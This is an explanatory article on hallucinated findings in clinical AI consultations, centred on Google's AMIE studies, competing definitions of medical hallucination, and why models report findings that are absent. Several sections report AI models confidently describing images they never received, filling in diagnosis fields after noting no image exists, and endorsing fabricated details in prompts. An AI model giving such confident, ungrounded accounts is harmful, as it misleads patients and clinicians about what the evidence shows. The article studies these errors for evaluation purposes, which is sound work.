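# Hallucinated findings in clinical AI dialogue and their effect on diagnostic accuracy

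## How does an AI system discuss a patient's images in a consultation?

Clinical AI dialogue is medical conversation in which a language model, a program that generates text in response to text, takes the part of the doctor or assists one. Early language-model systems of this kind worked with words alone. Patients, though, often have something to show: a photograph of a rash, a laboratory report, or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Newer systems accept such items. An artifact, in this field, is any image, heart tracing or document that a patient shares in a consultation. (Cardiologists also use the word for a glitch in a recording, which is not the meaning here.)

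A system that describes a patient's images, tracings or records can make a false finding, which is a statement that one of them shows something it does not. The term covers errors by doctors as well as AI systems, though AI researchers usually say "hallucination". A false finding can lead to a wrong diagnosis, and then to the wrong treatment or none.

Much of the direct evidence comes from the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a Google research system. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) compared a text-only version with primary care physicians in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) then gave AMIE the ability to read artifacts and compared it with physicians again in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, a May 2025 preprint. In that study, specialists also checked what AMIE and the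 physicians reported about each artifact.

### A consultation about chest pain

One transcript in the preprint begins with a 39-year-old man, played by an actor, writing that his chest has hurt for a week. AMIE asks where it hurts and what the pain feels like. He answers that the pain is just left of the breastbone and gets worse when he breathes in deeply or presses on it. Over several rounds, AMIE asks about injuries, medicines, family history and habits. He then mentions a report from a diagnostic centre and says he is worried about his heart. AMIE asks to see the report, and he uploads a picture of an ECG.

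In its next message, AMIE comments separately on the ECG's heart rate, rhythm, and six features of the curve recorded for each heartbeat. It describes all eight as unremarkable and the ECG as normal overall, but cautions that a normal ECG does not rule out every heart condition. It then asks when the patient had the ECG and whether he has noticed swelling or fever. AMIE suggests that the pain probably comes from the chest wall, most likely from costochondritis, an inflammation of the cartilage between the ribs and the breastbone, and recommends an examination in person. In the form it completes after the chat, AMIE lists ten possible conditions, and the first is costochondritis, the diagnosis the scenario's writers intended.

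A false finding can enter the consultation when the AI system describes the image. Until the upload, the facts of the case had come from the patient. AMIE then adds its own statements about what the tracing shows, and this patient, who had received no explanation of the report, can hardly check them. An error in the description would also have affected the advice, because AMIE twice cites the normal ECG as a reason to think a heart problem less likely. A false finding can also enter through the form at the end, which asks for the main findings in the image.

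A PCP saw the same actor for the same case and read the ECG differently. The physician reported enlarged T waves (the T wave is the last large bump of each heartbeat's curve) in five of the leads, suspected angina or a heart attack, and sent the patient to the emergency department. This contradicts AMIE's reading, so either the physician reported a change that was not there or AMIE missed a real one. Saab and colleagues give no specialist rating for this pair, and the transcripts alone are not enough to tell which reading is right. The scenario's answer, costochondritis, supports AMIE's reading but does not prove it, because the writers fitted the patient's story to an existing tracing.

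The actor also reported different symptoms in the two conversations. He told the physician that he had some difficulty breathing and was sweating a little, but told AMIE that he was not short of breath. The physician therefore had a reason besides the tracing to suspect a heart problem. Because of this difference, a doubtful reading of the tracing may not have caused a wrong diagnosis that followed it.

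### What the model takes in and puts out

AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose multimodal model from Google. *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery* defines multimodal models broadly as models that accept data from two or more domains, some of which can produce images as well as text. The models relevant to clinical dialogue take in text and images and produce text. At each turn, the model receives the conversation so far, including any pictures, and instructions from the software around it, then generates the next message. The software also keeps running notes on the patient and uses them to choose the next step, a method that Saab and colleagues call state-aware reasoning.

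When the system receives an artifact, its instructions require a detailed description. For skin, it describes the form, colour and distribution of the marks. For an ECG, it describes the rate, the rhythm and the main waves and intervals, which is why the reading in the chest pain case was itemised. Because the output is ordinary prose, a sentence about a T wave reads the same whether or not the curve supports it, and a reader can only tell by checking the ECG itself.

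Describing an image in detail also gives AMIE more chances to make an error than a terse doctor has. In another pair of transcripts, about bumps on a woman's forearm, AMIE described their colour, shape and arrangement in the photograph, while the PCP never directly described the photograph and openly relied on the patient's words. Both correctly diagnosed a viral skin infection. But a physician who describes nothing in the chat cannot report a false finding there, which limits any comparison of error counts.

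### Ranked lists and how to score them

A differential diagnosis is a list of possible conditions ranked by likelihood. Clinicians revise the list as they learn more, in what *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* describes as an iterative process of weighing several possibilities. In the AMIE study, AMIE and the PCPs each had to submit three to ten conditions after each consultation.

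The usual score for such lists is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is among the first k entries. If the correct condition is first on the list in one case, third in another and fourth in the last, top-1 accuracy is 33%, top-3 accuracy is 67% and top-4 accuracy is 100%. The physician in the chest pain case, for example, listed costochondritis fourth, after heart attack, pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) and acid reflux.

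Top-k accuracy cannot fall as k grows, and a longer list has more chances to contain the answer. This affects the comparison between doctors and a language model in the text-only study by Tu and colleagues, where AMIE always gave ten conditions and the PCPs gave 5.36 on average. Top-1 and top-3 accuracy are therefore fairer comparisons, since everyone had to list at least three conditions. Top-k accuracy also ignores how serious a mistake is, so sending a man with sore cartilage to the emergency department counts the same as sending a man with a heart attack home.

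An entry can match the correct answer even when the wording differs, as with "pleurisy" and "pleuritis", two names for one condition. To decide whether entries matched, Saab and colleagues used an auto-rater, a language model that scores consultations or diagnoses in place of a human. This choice has some support from Tu and colleagues, who had scored their text-only consultations both by majority vote of three specialists and by a model, and found the same overall trends with marginal differences in accuracy.

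### The design of the multimodal AMIE study

Saab and colleagues adapted the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a format from medical education, to a chat window where actors could send text and images. In an OSCE, candidates go through a series of timed stations. At each station, an actor plays a patient, and examiners score the consultation against a checklist. Unlike a written examination, the format tests what a candidate does with a patient.

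The researchers developed 105 scenarios with two organisations that run OSCEs in Canada and India. Each scenario centred on one of three kinds of artifact: smartphone photographs of skin, ECGs, or clinical documents such as laboratory reports. The skin photographs came from SCIN, a public collection of images contributed by internet users, and the ECGs came from PTB-XL, a public set of about 22,000 recordings with labels validated by cardiologists. The OSCE organisations wrote the documents themselves. Some cases were normal, which was sensible because the test would otherwise not penalise a reader who finds something wrong in every image.

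Three choices made the scenarios hard:

- Neither the image nor the patient's history was enough by itself for a confident diagnosis. Dermatologists, cardiologists and internists checked that the two complemented each other.
- For skin and ECG cases, the team deliberately picked difficult images whose diagnostic labels were ambiguous.
- Half of the ECG and document cases used smartphone photographs of a computer screen, to imitate the poor images that patients send in practice.

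The study is useful for examining false findings because diagnosis requires both the image and the history. If the history alone had been enough, a misread image would have done no harm and the study could not have detected any. The ambiguous labels keep the test from being too easy, but where experts hesitate over the diagnosis, they may also disagree about what the image shows. The writers composed the histories to fit existing images, so a history may not match what happened to the person in the photograph, and a "correct" diagnosis is correct only for the scenario.

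The same patient actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a PCP, in random order and without being told which was which, for a total of 210 consultations. The 19 board-certified PCPs, ten in India and nine in Canada, had a median of six years' experience after residency. The number of actors is unclear because the abstract gives 25, while the methods section gives 20, ten in each country.

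After each chat, the actor rated the experience, and AMIE or the PCP filled in a form with the differential diagnosis, a management plan and the main image findings. Eighteen specialists in dermatology, cardiology and internal medicine then assessed the transcripts and forms, with three specialists from the relevant field reviewing each consultation. They assessed the quality of the consultation and the handling of the artifact, including whether AMIE or the PCP had reported something that was not there.

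AMIE's lists contained the correct condition more often than the physicians' lists at every length from one to ten entries, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between scenarios but not for differences between individual physicians. Nineteen physicians conducted the 105 consultations, five or six each, so a few weak or strong performers could move the physicians' average by more than the p-value accounts for.

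The blinding was probably imperfect. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style might have given AMIE away, and in their skin transcript, AMIE responds to the actor's request for a referral by saying that "as an AI" it cannot provide one. The actor saw that message, and the specialists may have seen it too, since they worked from transcripts. It is unknown how many other consultations contained a similar giveaway. Recognizing AMIE is unlikely to affect a count of the correct answers in a list much, but it could more easily affect ratings of empathy or of the quality of an explanation.

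Text chat may also have handicapped the doctors. Saab and Freyberg (2025) concede in *AMIE gains vision* that the set-up under-represents clinicians' expertise, because they worked in an unfamiliar setting without their usual tools. In later pilot results from *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), an automated evaluation scored the PCPs' history taking at 57.5% in text chat and 77.5% by voice, while AMIE scored 78.3% in both. The PCPs' scores for reasoning and diagnosis varied little by medium (75.0% in text, 80.0% by voice, 76.2% with video). The margins of error are wide, but the pattern suggests that typing hurt the doctors' questioning more than their conclusions.

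Google has since tested AMIE beyond chat with actors. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the full video study, which comprised 300 live consultations over 100 scenarios, with 30 primary care physicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested the system in a working primary care clinic. This time the physicians had the advantage, because they could read AMIE's transcript and summary, while AMIE had no access to health records and could not examine anyone. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (October 2026) announced a peer-reviewed evaluation of AMIE in a primary care clinic.

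Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the multimodal study. All the authors are or were Alphabet employees and may own its stock. They published the general method but withheld the code and exact prompts, citing the risks of unmonitored medical use, so outside researchers cannot rerun the system on the same cases.

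## What counts as a hallucinated finding?

Saab and colleagues count any report of something not present in the artifact as a hallucination, whether AMIE or a physician made the report. This definition allows the two to be compared, because errors that only software can make would have no human baseline.

Whether a finding is false depends on the artifact, not the patient. Suppose AMIE reports that an ECG shows signs of an old heart attack, but the tracing shows none. The finding is false even if the patient did have a heart attack years ago. If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, a doctor who correctly reports the printed result makes no false finding, even though the result is wrong for this patient. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots on the web, separates errors of factuality (false, outdated or unverifiable content) from errors of faithfulness (departures from what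 the user supplied). In these terms, a false finding is an error of faithfulness to the artifact.

Many researchers use "hallucination" for much more than this, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

### Broader definitions

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any model output that is wrong, illogical or unsupported by authoritative medical evidence, if the fault could change a clinical decision. The paper's twelve types include an invented drug name, an invented clinical trial, unsafe advice to a pregnant patient, and a diagnosis of pneumonia that the laboratory results contradict. Most of these do not involve describing an artifact.

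This definition is narrower than the AMIE study's in one respect, though. If a doctor calls a tan mole brown and the difference doesn't affect the patient's care, the AMIE specialists can record a clinically insignificant hallucination, while Kim and colleagues would record none. Their definition also covers only models, so it cannot be used to compare models with physicians.

Other definitions are broad in different ways. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls medical hallucination an evolving umbrella term and divides it into seven categories, including faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a response passes only if its relevant claims are both grounded in the input and medically sound, so it would fail for either an invented potassium level or a false statement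 about a drug's safe dose.

Saab and colleagues themselves use a second definition. To test AMIE during development, they had a language model play the patient and an auto-rater check the conversation for four patterns:

- AMIE mentions something that the patient never reported or experienced.
- AMIE makes a mistaken assumption or recalls information incorrectly.
- AMIE claims access to patient databases or services that it should not have.
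- AMIE mentions a medicine that does not exist.

The auto-rater leaves errors in diagnostic and management reasoning out of this score. The patterns mostly describe errors that can occur in a text conversation, and none explicitly covers misreading an image, although a strict auto-rater might count that as a mistaken assumption. A low hallucination rate from the auto-rater is therefore weak evidence that AMIE describes photographs and tracings correctly.

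### Error categories in radiology reports

Researchers usually evaluate computer-written radiology reports by comparing each one with a radiologist's report on the same scan and sorting the discrepancies. *FineRadScore* (2024) and *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) both use six categories: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that isn't in the radiologist's report, and an omitted comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan.

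Radiologists often read a scan beside an older one and write that a shadow is "stable" or "larger", so comparisons have their own categories. A model may write the same about a patient who has only one scan, and researchers disagree about how to treat this error. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) classifies references to earlier measurements as incorrect findings. *FineRadScore* treats an invented comparison as unimportant for the patient's management if the rest of the statement is correct. Its example is calling a consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) stable. That seems lenient, since a doctor who believes the area has not changed for months may act with less urgency.

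A finding reported with the wrong location or severity is only partly false. If a scan shows fluid around the left lung and the report places it on the right, the fluid is real, but there is none on the right. *CRIMSON* (2026) counts this as an attribute error in a matched finding, and reserves "false finding" for an abnormality that the radiologist's report does not mention. A specialist who applied the AMIE definition literally could call the misplaced fluid a hallucination.

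Hallucinated findings can also be divided into those that contradict the source and those that go beyond it. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) has separate categories for an added finding and for an added finding that contradicts the reference. *Towards Reliable Medical Question Answering* (2024) calls a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the input and extrinsic if the input can neither confirm nor refute it. "Your heart is beating at 120" is intrinsic if the ECG shows a rate of 70. "Your last ECG looked the same" is extrinsic because a reader would need the patient's older records to check it.

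These methods share a weakness because they use the radiologist's report in place of the scan. If the radiologist missed a fracture and the computer reports it, the methods count this correct finding as false. Expert raters in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy* found clinically significant errors in some radiologists' reports where the matching AI report had none. The AMIE specialists could open the artifact itself, which is a better basis for judging that a finding is absent.

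### Omissions, wrong conclusions and ambiguous images

An omission is a failure to report something that is present. Reducing hallucinations can increase omissions, and vice versa. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which used intensive-care records from Ireland, evaluators found four hallucinations in summaries by one version of GPT-4 and none in those by ChatGPT or Llama 2. The study attributes the absence of hallucinations in the ChatGPT and Llama 2 summaries to their being less comprehensive, with fewer statements that could be wrong. The evaluators complained that crucial details were missing.

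Some taxonomies nevertheless count omissions as hallucinations. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination because leaving out a safety warning may do as much harm as making something up. That is a good reason to count omissions, but not to combine them with inventions, since a combined total cannot show whether a system reports too much or too little. One question in the MUH rubric has this limitation. The specialists gave a single score for how accurately the doctor identified the important findings, and both omitted and erroneous findings lowered it. Only the rubric's separate questions about hallucination measure false findings on their own.

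The error of calling an abnormal ECG "normal" is harder to classify. Taken literally, the statement is false. Kim and colleagues list a similar error as a hallucination, in which a model writes that a CT scan shows no liver abnormality although the accompanying report describes a suspicious lesion. *CRIMSON*, by contrast, classifies an abnormality absent from the computer's report as a missing finding. That classification is more useful here, because otherwise an omission would become a false finding whenever the doctor added a word of reassurance. So if the T waves in the chest pain consultation really were enlarged, AMIE's error was an omission.

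A wrong conclusion from a correct finding is a reasoning error. *RadCoT*, a study of error detection in radiology reports, gives the example of a report that correctly describes a large lung mass but recommends observation instead of immediate treatment. Kim and colleagues count many reasoning errors as hallucinations, including one answer that was incomplete rather than false. In that example, a model correctly noted that a patient's globulins (a group of blood proteins) were high and said this indicated increased production of immunoglobulins, or antibodies. Kim and colleagues marked this as a misinterpretation because the cause was HIV activating many antibody-producing cells, but that activation does increase antibody production.

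Separating reasoning errors from hallucinations matters for any study of diagnostic accuracy. If a wrong diagnosis counts as a hallucination, consultations with hallucinations will have lower accuracy by definition, even if no one misread an image. The AMIE specialists' definition avoids this circularity, since a doctor can describe an artifact perfectly and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

The AMIE definition is less helpful for the study's deliberately ambiguous images, because the rubric has no separate answer for a reading that some experts would accept and others reject. One specialist's disagreement does not make a defensible reading a false finding. It is reasonable to call a statement a false finding if competent readers who look at the artifact again would rule it out, and to call the case a disagreement if they would split.

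The certainty of the wording also matters. When an ECG tracing is doubtful, "there may be slight ST elevation" (a rise in the part of the curve just before the T wave) can be a fair description even though "there is ST elevation" is not. *RadMatch* (2026), a study of methods for grading radiology reports, has a separate category for errors of certainty, which made up 14% of the errors its radiologists logged. Bahamonde, a physician, writes in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* (2026) that "unverified is not false", although hallucinations blur the distinction between what someone observed, inferred and verified.

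### Clinically significant and insignificant errors

The AMIE specialists marked each hallucination as clinically significant or insignificant, but the rubric does not define the two grades. Other researchers grade errors by their effect on clinical decisions. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. *CRIMSON* treats naming the wrong lung as significant but a small difference in position within the same lobe as negligible. It also treats confusing "small" with "large" as significant, but not confusing "small" with "tiny".

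*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) adds a "critical" grade for reports that contradict themselves, for example by describing a structure previously reported as absent, because such contradictions can severely undermine clinicians' trust. This is a different kind of harm from a wrong decision about one patient.

Even experts who accept the same definition may disagree about how to classify an error. For *RadMatch*, researchers planted errors in radiology reports, intending all of them to be clinically significant. Two of four radiologists read each report without knowing which errors the researchers had planted. The radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations insignificant, because an added finding is often benign. This figure may not hold for a model's own mistakes. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, doctors graded 44% of the hallucinated sentences as major, compared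 with about 17% of the omissions.

The patient's situation also affects the grade. *FineRadScore* lists an old-looking rib fracture among the errors that would not change management. This is sensible for most adults, but a healed rib fracture in an infant would lead doctors to ask about abuse. Graders judge what an error could do, so the patient may still receive the right diagnosis after an error graded as significant.

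### Invented details in records

False findings also occur in text. A model that summarises a consultation or a hospital record may add a symptom, drug or test result that the source does not contain. Checking for them is easier than with an image, because the reader can compare sentences with sentences. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians do this for notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations, and they divided the hallucinations into four types:

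- **Fabrication:** the note contains information that is not in the transcript.
- **Negation:** the note denies a clinically relevant fact.
- **Causality:** the note gives a cause for a condition that nobody in the consultation gave.
- **Contextual:** the note mixes topics that are unrelated in the transcript.

They also had clinicians write notes from transcripts and judged those notes by the same standard, much as Saab and colleagues did with the PCPs.

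Unlike images, records can contain conclusions, such as a doctor's view of what caused a symptom, and a model can invent these like anything else in the record. If a doctor looks at a rash and wrongly blames a new medicine, the doctor has made a reasoning error. If a summary includes that conclusion when the doctor never reached it, the summary contains a false finding, because it misreports the consultation.

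AI systems can also invent treatments. In the Irish study, one GPT-4 summary mentioned a blood transfusion for low platelets, which the evaluators listed as a hallucination of minor clinical significance. Kim and colleagues describe speech transcription software that inserted "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a nonexistent medicine that the speaker had not mentioned.

A summary can use new wording without inventing a finding. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines a hallucination as clinical information that is neither present in the source nor entailed by it. This standard casts doubt on another example from Kim and colleagues, in which a patient's note said that she denied oedema (swelling caused by fluid) and a model's summary said that she denied leg swelling. Kim and colleagues call leg swelling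 a hallucinated symptom because oedema can affect any part of the body. But a patient who denies oedema anywhere also denies it in her legs, so the summary lost some information without adding a false statement.

Every summary leaves something out, so Asgari and colleagues counted a missing sentence as an omission only if it was clinically relevant. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* separates inaccuracies from hallucinations and omissions, so its hallucination count may exclude real facts that the model garbled.

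### Six statements under four definitions

Suppose a woman uploads an ECG and a laboratory report. The ECG shows a regular rhythm and clearly inverted T waves in several leads, and there is no earlier ECG. The laboratory report shows that her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is slightly low, but it does not include ferritin, a measure of stored iron. The table applies the definitions to six statements that a doctor or AI system might make to her. Atrial fibrillation, in the first row, is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

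| Statement | AMIE specialists' definition | Kim and colleagues | AMIE auto-rater | Radiology categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ECG shows atrial fibrillation." | Hallucination | Hallucination | Unclear | False finding |
| "The ECG is normal." | Omission | Hallucination | Unclear | Omission |
| "Your T waves have not changed since your last ECG." | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Non-existent comparison |
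| "Your ferritin is very low." | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | False finding |
| "Your haemoglobin is dangerously low." | Unclear | Hallucination | Unclear | Wrong severity |
| "Your haemoglobin is slightly low, so you have bowel cancer." | Reasoning error | Hallucination | Excluded as reasoning | No category |

The definitions agree fully only about the ferritin. All six statements could change a decision about the patient, so Kim and colleagues would count all six as hallucinations if a model made them. Only two are false findings in the radiological sense. People who agree on the facts could therefore count either two or six hallucinations in the same consultation, depending on the definition they use.

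The "unclear" entries come from gaps in the definitions. The haemoglobin is low, as the fifth statement implies, but the report does not show a dangerous level. One specialist might call the statement a finding that is not present, and another might call it a real finding with the wrong emphasis. For the auto-rater, it is unclear whether misreading an artifact counts as a mistaken assumption or incorrect recall.

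### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that the word suggests language models perceive things and are conscious, for which they see no evidence. They prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect, which doctors see in dementia and after some brain injuries. They concede that "hallucination" is more widely understood and more evocative. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, argues that clinicians will recognise "confabulation" more readily. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their own term, which also comes from human illness, may make the models seem human.

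Their argument applies better to text than to images. A multimodal model does receive a picture, so an error in describing it is more like a perceptual error than an invented citation is, even if the model experiences nothing. The error still differs from a psychiatric hallucination because the model has misdescribed a real image. The term "confabulation", which Smith and colleagues describe as the production of a false memory, suits an invented symptom in a summary but not a misread T wave.

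Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They apply it only to wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them. For example, a model asked for the target of a cancer drug may name the right mutation on one attempt and the wrong one on the next. Farquhar and colleagues consider it unhelpful to group these errors with consistent ones, such as those caused by wrong training data. A model that reports atrial fibrillation every time it is given the same normal ECG makes a false finding but does not confabulate in this sense.

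Their distinction is useful to engineers, who can run a model many times and may need different fixes for different causes. It is less useful to a specialist reading one transcript, who can see that a finding is absent from the ECG but cannot tell whether the model would report it again. It also doesn't obviously apply to a physician who read the ECG once.

Saab and colleagues use "misreporting" alongside "hallucination". "Misreporting" doesn't imply a cause and can describe errors by doctors as well as machines, but it could also cover a wrong severity or an omission. "False finding", which radiology researchers already use, doesn't imply a cause either, and it excludes omissions.

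## Why do models report findings that are not there?

A multimodal model describes an ECG or a photograph by generating words that are likely given the text and picture it has received. The text can suggest a finding so strongly that the picture hardly affects the description. Sometimes the model describes a picture when it has no usable one. It can also repeat a false detail from the text, and some pictures are hard for it to read. These causes overlap in a real consultation, but researchers can partly separate them by changing one input at a time.

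### Text that outweighs the image

Developers commonly build multimodal models on language models already trained on enormous amounts of text. They then train the model to give the right answers to questions about images. Nothing in this training forces the model to use the image. If the words "heavy smoker" and "weight loss" are enough to predict that the answer is a lung mass, a model that ignores the X-ray does as well as one that examines it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) offers the hypothesis that models learn this shortcut, but does not identify the mechanism inside any model.

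Doctors use the patient's story too, and they should, because it changes how likely a disease is before anyone looks at the tracing. The tracing then changes the likelihood again. In an invented example, the story puts the odds of atrial fibrillation at four to one in favour, and the tracing is 20 times more typical of a heart without it. The combined odds are 4 × 1/20 = 1/5, or five to one against. A reader who gives the tracing too little weight, treating it as only twice as typical of a heart without atrial fibrillation, gets 4 × 1/2 = 2, or two to one in favour. Models may not calculate odds this way, but they can make the same kind of error. The error becomes a false finding when the reader also writes that the tracing shows the irregular rhythm the story led them to expect.

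One way to measure how much the text influences a model's answer is to leave out the image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images without attaching any. The questions came from 12 simulated patients who differed in age, gender and race. In an interview for Sapio's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (2026), Vohra said that Claude diagnosed melanoma in nearly every response to a 65-year-old white man asking about a mole. GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, for roughly 77% of young Black patients who asked about a chest X-ray.

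Both diseases are more common in those groups, so the models were following a real medical pattern. They greatly exaggerated it, though, since Sapio cites an estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma. When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude went from diagnosing melanoma 94% of the time to refusing every time, while GPT-5.4's answers kept the same pattern. If a real image were attached, the models would also have its contents to go on, and *Hearsay* did not measure how often the same associations would override what the image shows.

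### Descriptions of missing images

Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" to mean a confident description of an image that the model never received. This is the clearest kind of false finding, because there is no image for the description to match. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models without attaching an image. Another model counted each answer as a mirage unless the answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average.

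The models described missing medical images in detail. GPT-5 wrote a structured chest X-ray report that noted no acute abnormality, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke in the left half of the brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each listing the textbook features of that tissue.

Asadi and colleagues tested which diagnoses Gemini 3 Pro gave most often by asking it 200 times about each of five missing medical images, including an ECG and an image of a mole. Taken together, diagnoses of disease outnumbered the normal readings and the refusals. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment were among the most common. A failed upload could therefore send a healthy person to hospital. A report like GPT-5's could also falsely reassure someone who is sick.

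The wording around a question affects how often models report findings from an image they were not given. An instruction to base statements on visual evidence, which researchers use to improve accuracy when there is an image, raised the mirage rate of most models to between 90% and 100%. Consumer chat apps detected missing images more often than the same companies' models did through their APIs, but adding a line listing one attachment removed most of this advantage. Medical software could easily send such a line when an upload has failed.

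Other researchers have tested unsuitable images as well as missing ones. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on samples from ten subject areas, in which the image could be unrelated to the question, blank or random noise. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used blank images and real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question. Hallucination rates vary widely.

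| Study | Image the models received | Share of responses with an ungrounded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | None | Over 60% on average |
| Miah and colleagues | Unrelated, blank or noise | 57.3% to 75.0%, depending on the model |
| *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* | Blank or from a different question | 45.0% to 88.2%, depending on the model and training run |
| *Hearsay* | None | 18% |

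Vohra's rate of 18% is the low outlier, even though *Hearsay* took its question template and judging method from Asadi and colleagues. Some of the models were newer and all the questions were medical, and either difference might explain the lower rate. But 18% is still high for a consultation, since the right response to a missing image is always to ask for it.

*Hearsay* also describes answers that are easy to miss in an audit, in which the model writes that there is no image but still fills in the diagnosis field. In the group of questions where the patient's details affected the answers most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses were of this kind. This is a concern for any system that, like AMIE, completes a form after the chat, because a clinician may read only the form.

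Mirages probably result from a gap in the training data. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the usual training material contains no missing or mismatched images, so models never learn how to respond to them. The researchers trained ten models to decline when an image was missing or mismatched, and the rate of ungrounded answers fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%. They changed only adapters, small add-on components in the language part of the models, which suggests that the models were already receiving enough information to recognise a blank image but were not using it. After training, the models stopped answering questions about blank images, and the remaining errors involved real images of the right kind from the wrong case. However, the models also sometimes refused to answer questions about valid images.

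#### Correct answers without the image

A model can also answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image understanding, first with the images and then without them. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the medical tests were among the easiest to answer without images.

Part of the accuracy that models keep without images is luck. One of the medical tests has 430 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 75% with the images, guessing would still achieve two thirds of that score. But luck cannot explain another experiment by Asadi and colleagues, who trained a small text-only model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed the leading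 multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently infer many of the answers from the wording of the questions and answer options.

High scores on such tests are therefore poor evidence that a model reads images well. The same doubt applies to single consultations. In the chest pain transcript, the patient's story suggested chest wall pain, and AMIE described the ECG as normal. AMIE may have read the ECG correctly, but a system that ignored it and relied on the story could have written much the same thing.

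### False details in the prompt

In the tests so far, the model itself invented the finding. A model can also build on an invented detail in the prompt. Omar, Sorin and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their paper from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, appeared in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025.

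Physicians wrote 300 short cases, each with one fabricated detail, such as an imaginary syndrome or laboratory test. The researchers asked six language models to interpret the cases. A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the fabricated detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, but not if it expressed doubt or left the detail out (Medical Economics, *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation*, 2025).

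GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate, at 53% of cases, and a version of DeepSeek had the highest, at more than 80%. When Omar and colleagues added a one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies, the average rate across all six models fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell to 23%. They also found slightly higher odds of hallucination in the shorter version of the cases, where the fabricated detail had less genuine information around it.

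The caution worked without teaching the models any medicine, so they must already have been able to detect that some of the fabricated terms were doubtful. By default, they accepted those terms anyway. Language models learn to give helpful answers to the questions they are asked, and most questions in their training material rest on true premises. But a warning could also make a model treat a genuine but unfamiliar detail, such as the name of a rare disease, as doubtful.

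Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, made no significant difference to the hallucinations. If random word choice had caused them, a lower temperature should have reduced them. The result suggests that accepting the false detail was often the model's most likely response.

A model that repeats a made-up test result from a record has reported the record correctly, so some of these hallucinations are not false findings. In image reading, the problem arises when, for example, a patient says a previous doctor saw signs of an old heart attack on the ECG, and the model then describes those signs in a tracing that does not show them. Omar and colleagues did not test this directly because they used only text. They also used fictional terms, and a false detail that sounds ordinary may be harder to notice.

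### Images that models read poorly

Sometimes the model uses the image but cannot make out the relevant details. During AMIE's development, Saab and colleagues used isolated artifacts to test perception separately from conversation.

An ECG is probably harder for a model to read than a laboratory report. A laboratory report gives its findings in printed words and numbers, which are common in the material that models learn from, whereas an ECG shows them as small differences in the height and timing of a curve. On standard ECG paper, a rise of one or two millimetres in a particular part of the curve can be a sign of a heart attack. If software shrinks a page 250 millimetres wide to 1,000 pixels, one millimetre takes up only four pixels. A slightly tilted smartphone photograph of a screen, like those in half of the AMIE study's ECG cases, can distort a difference that small.

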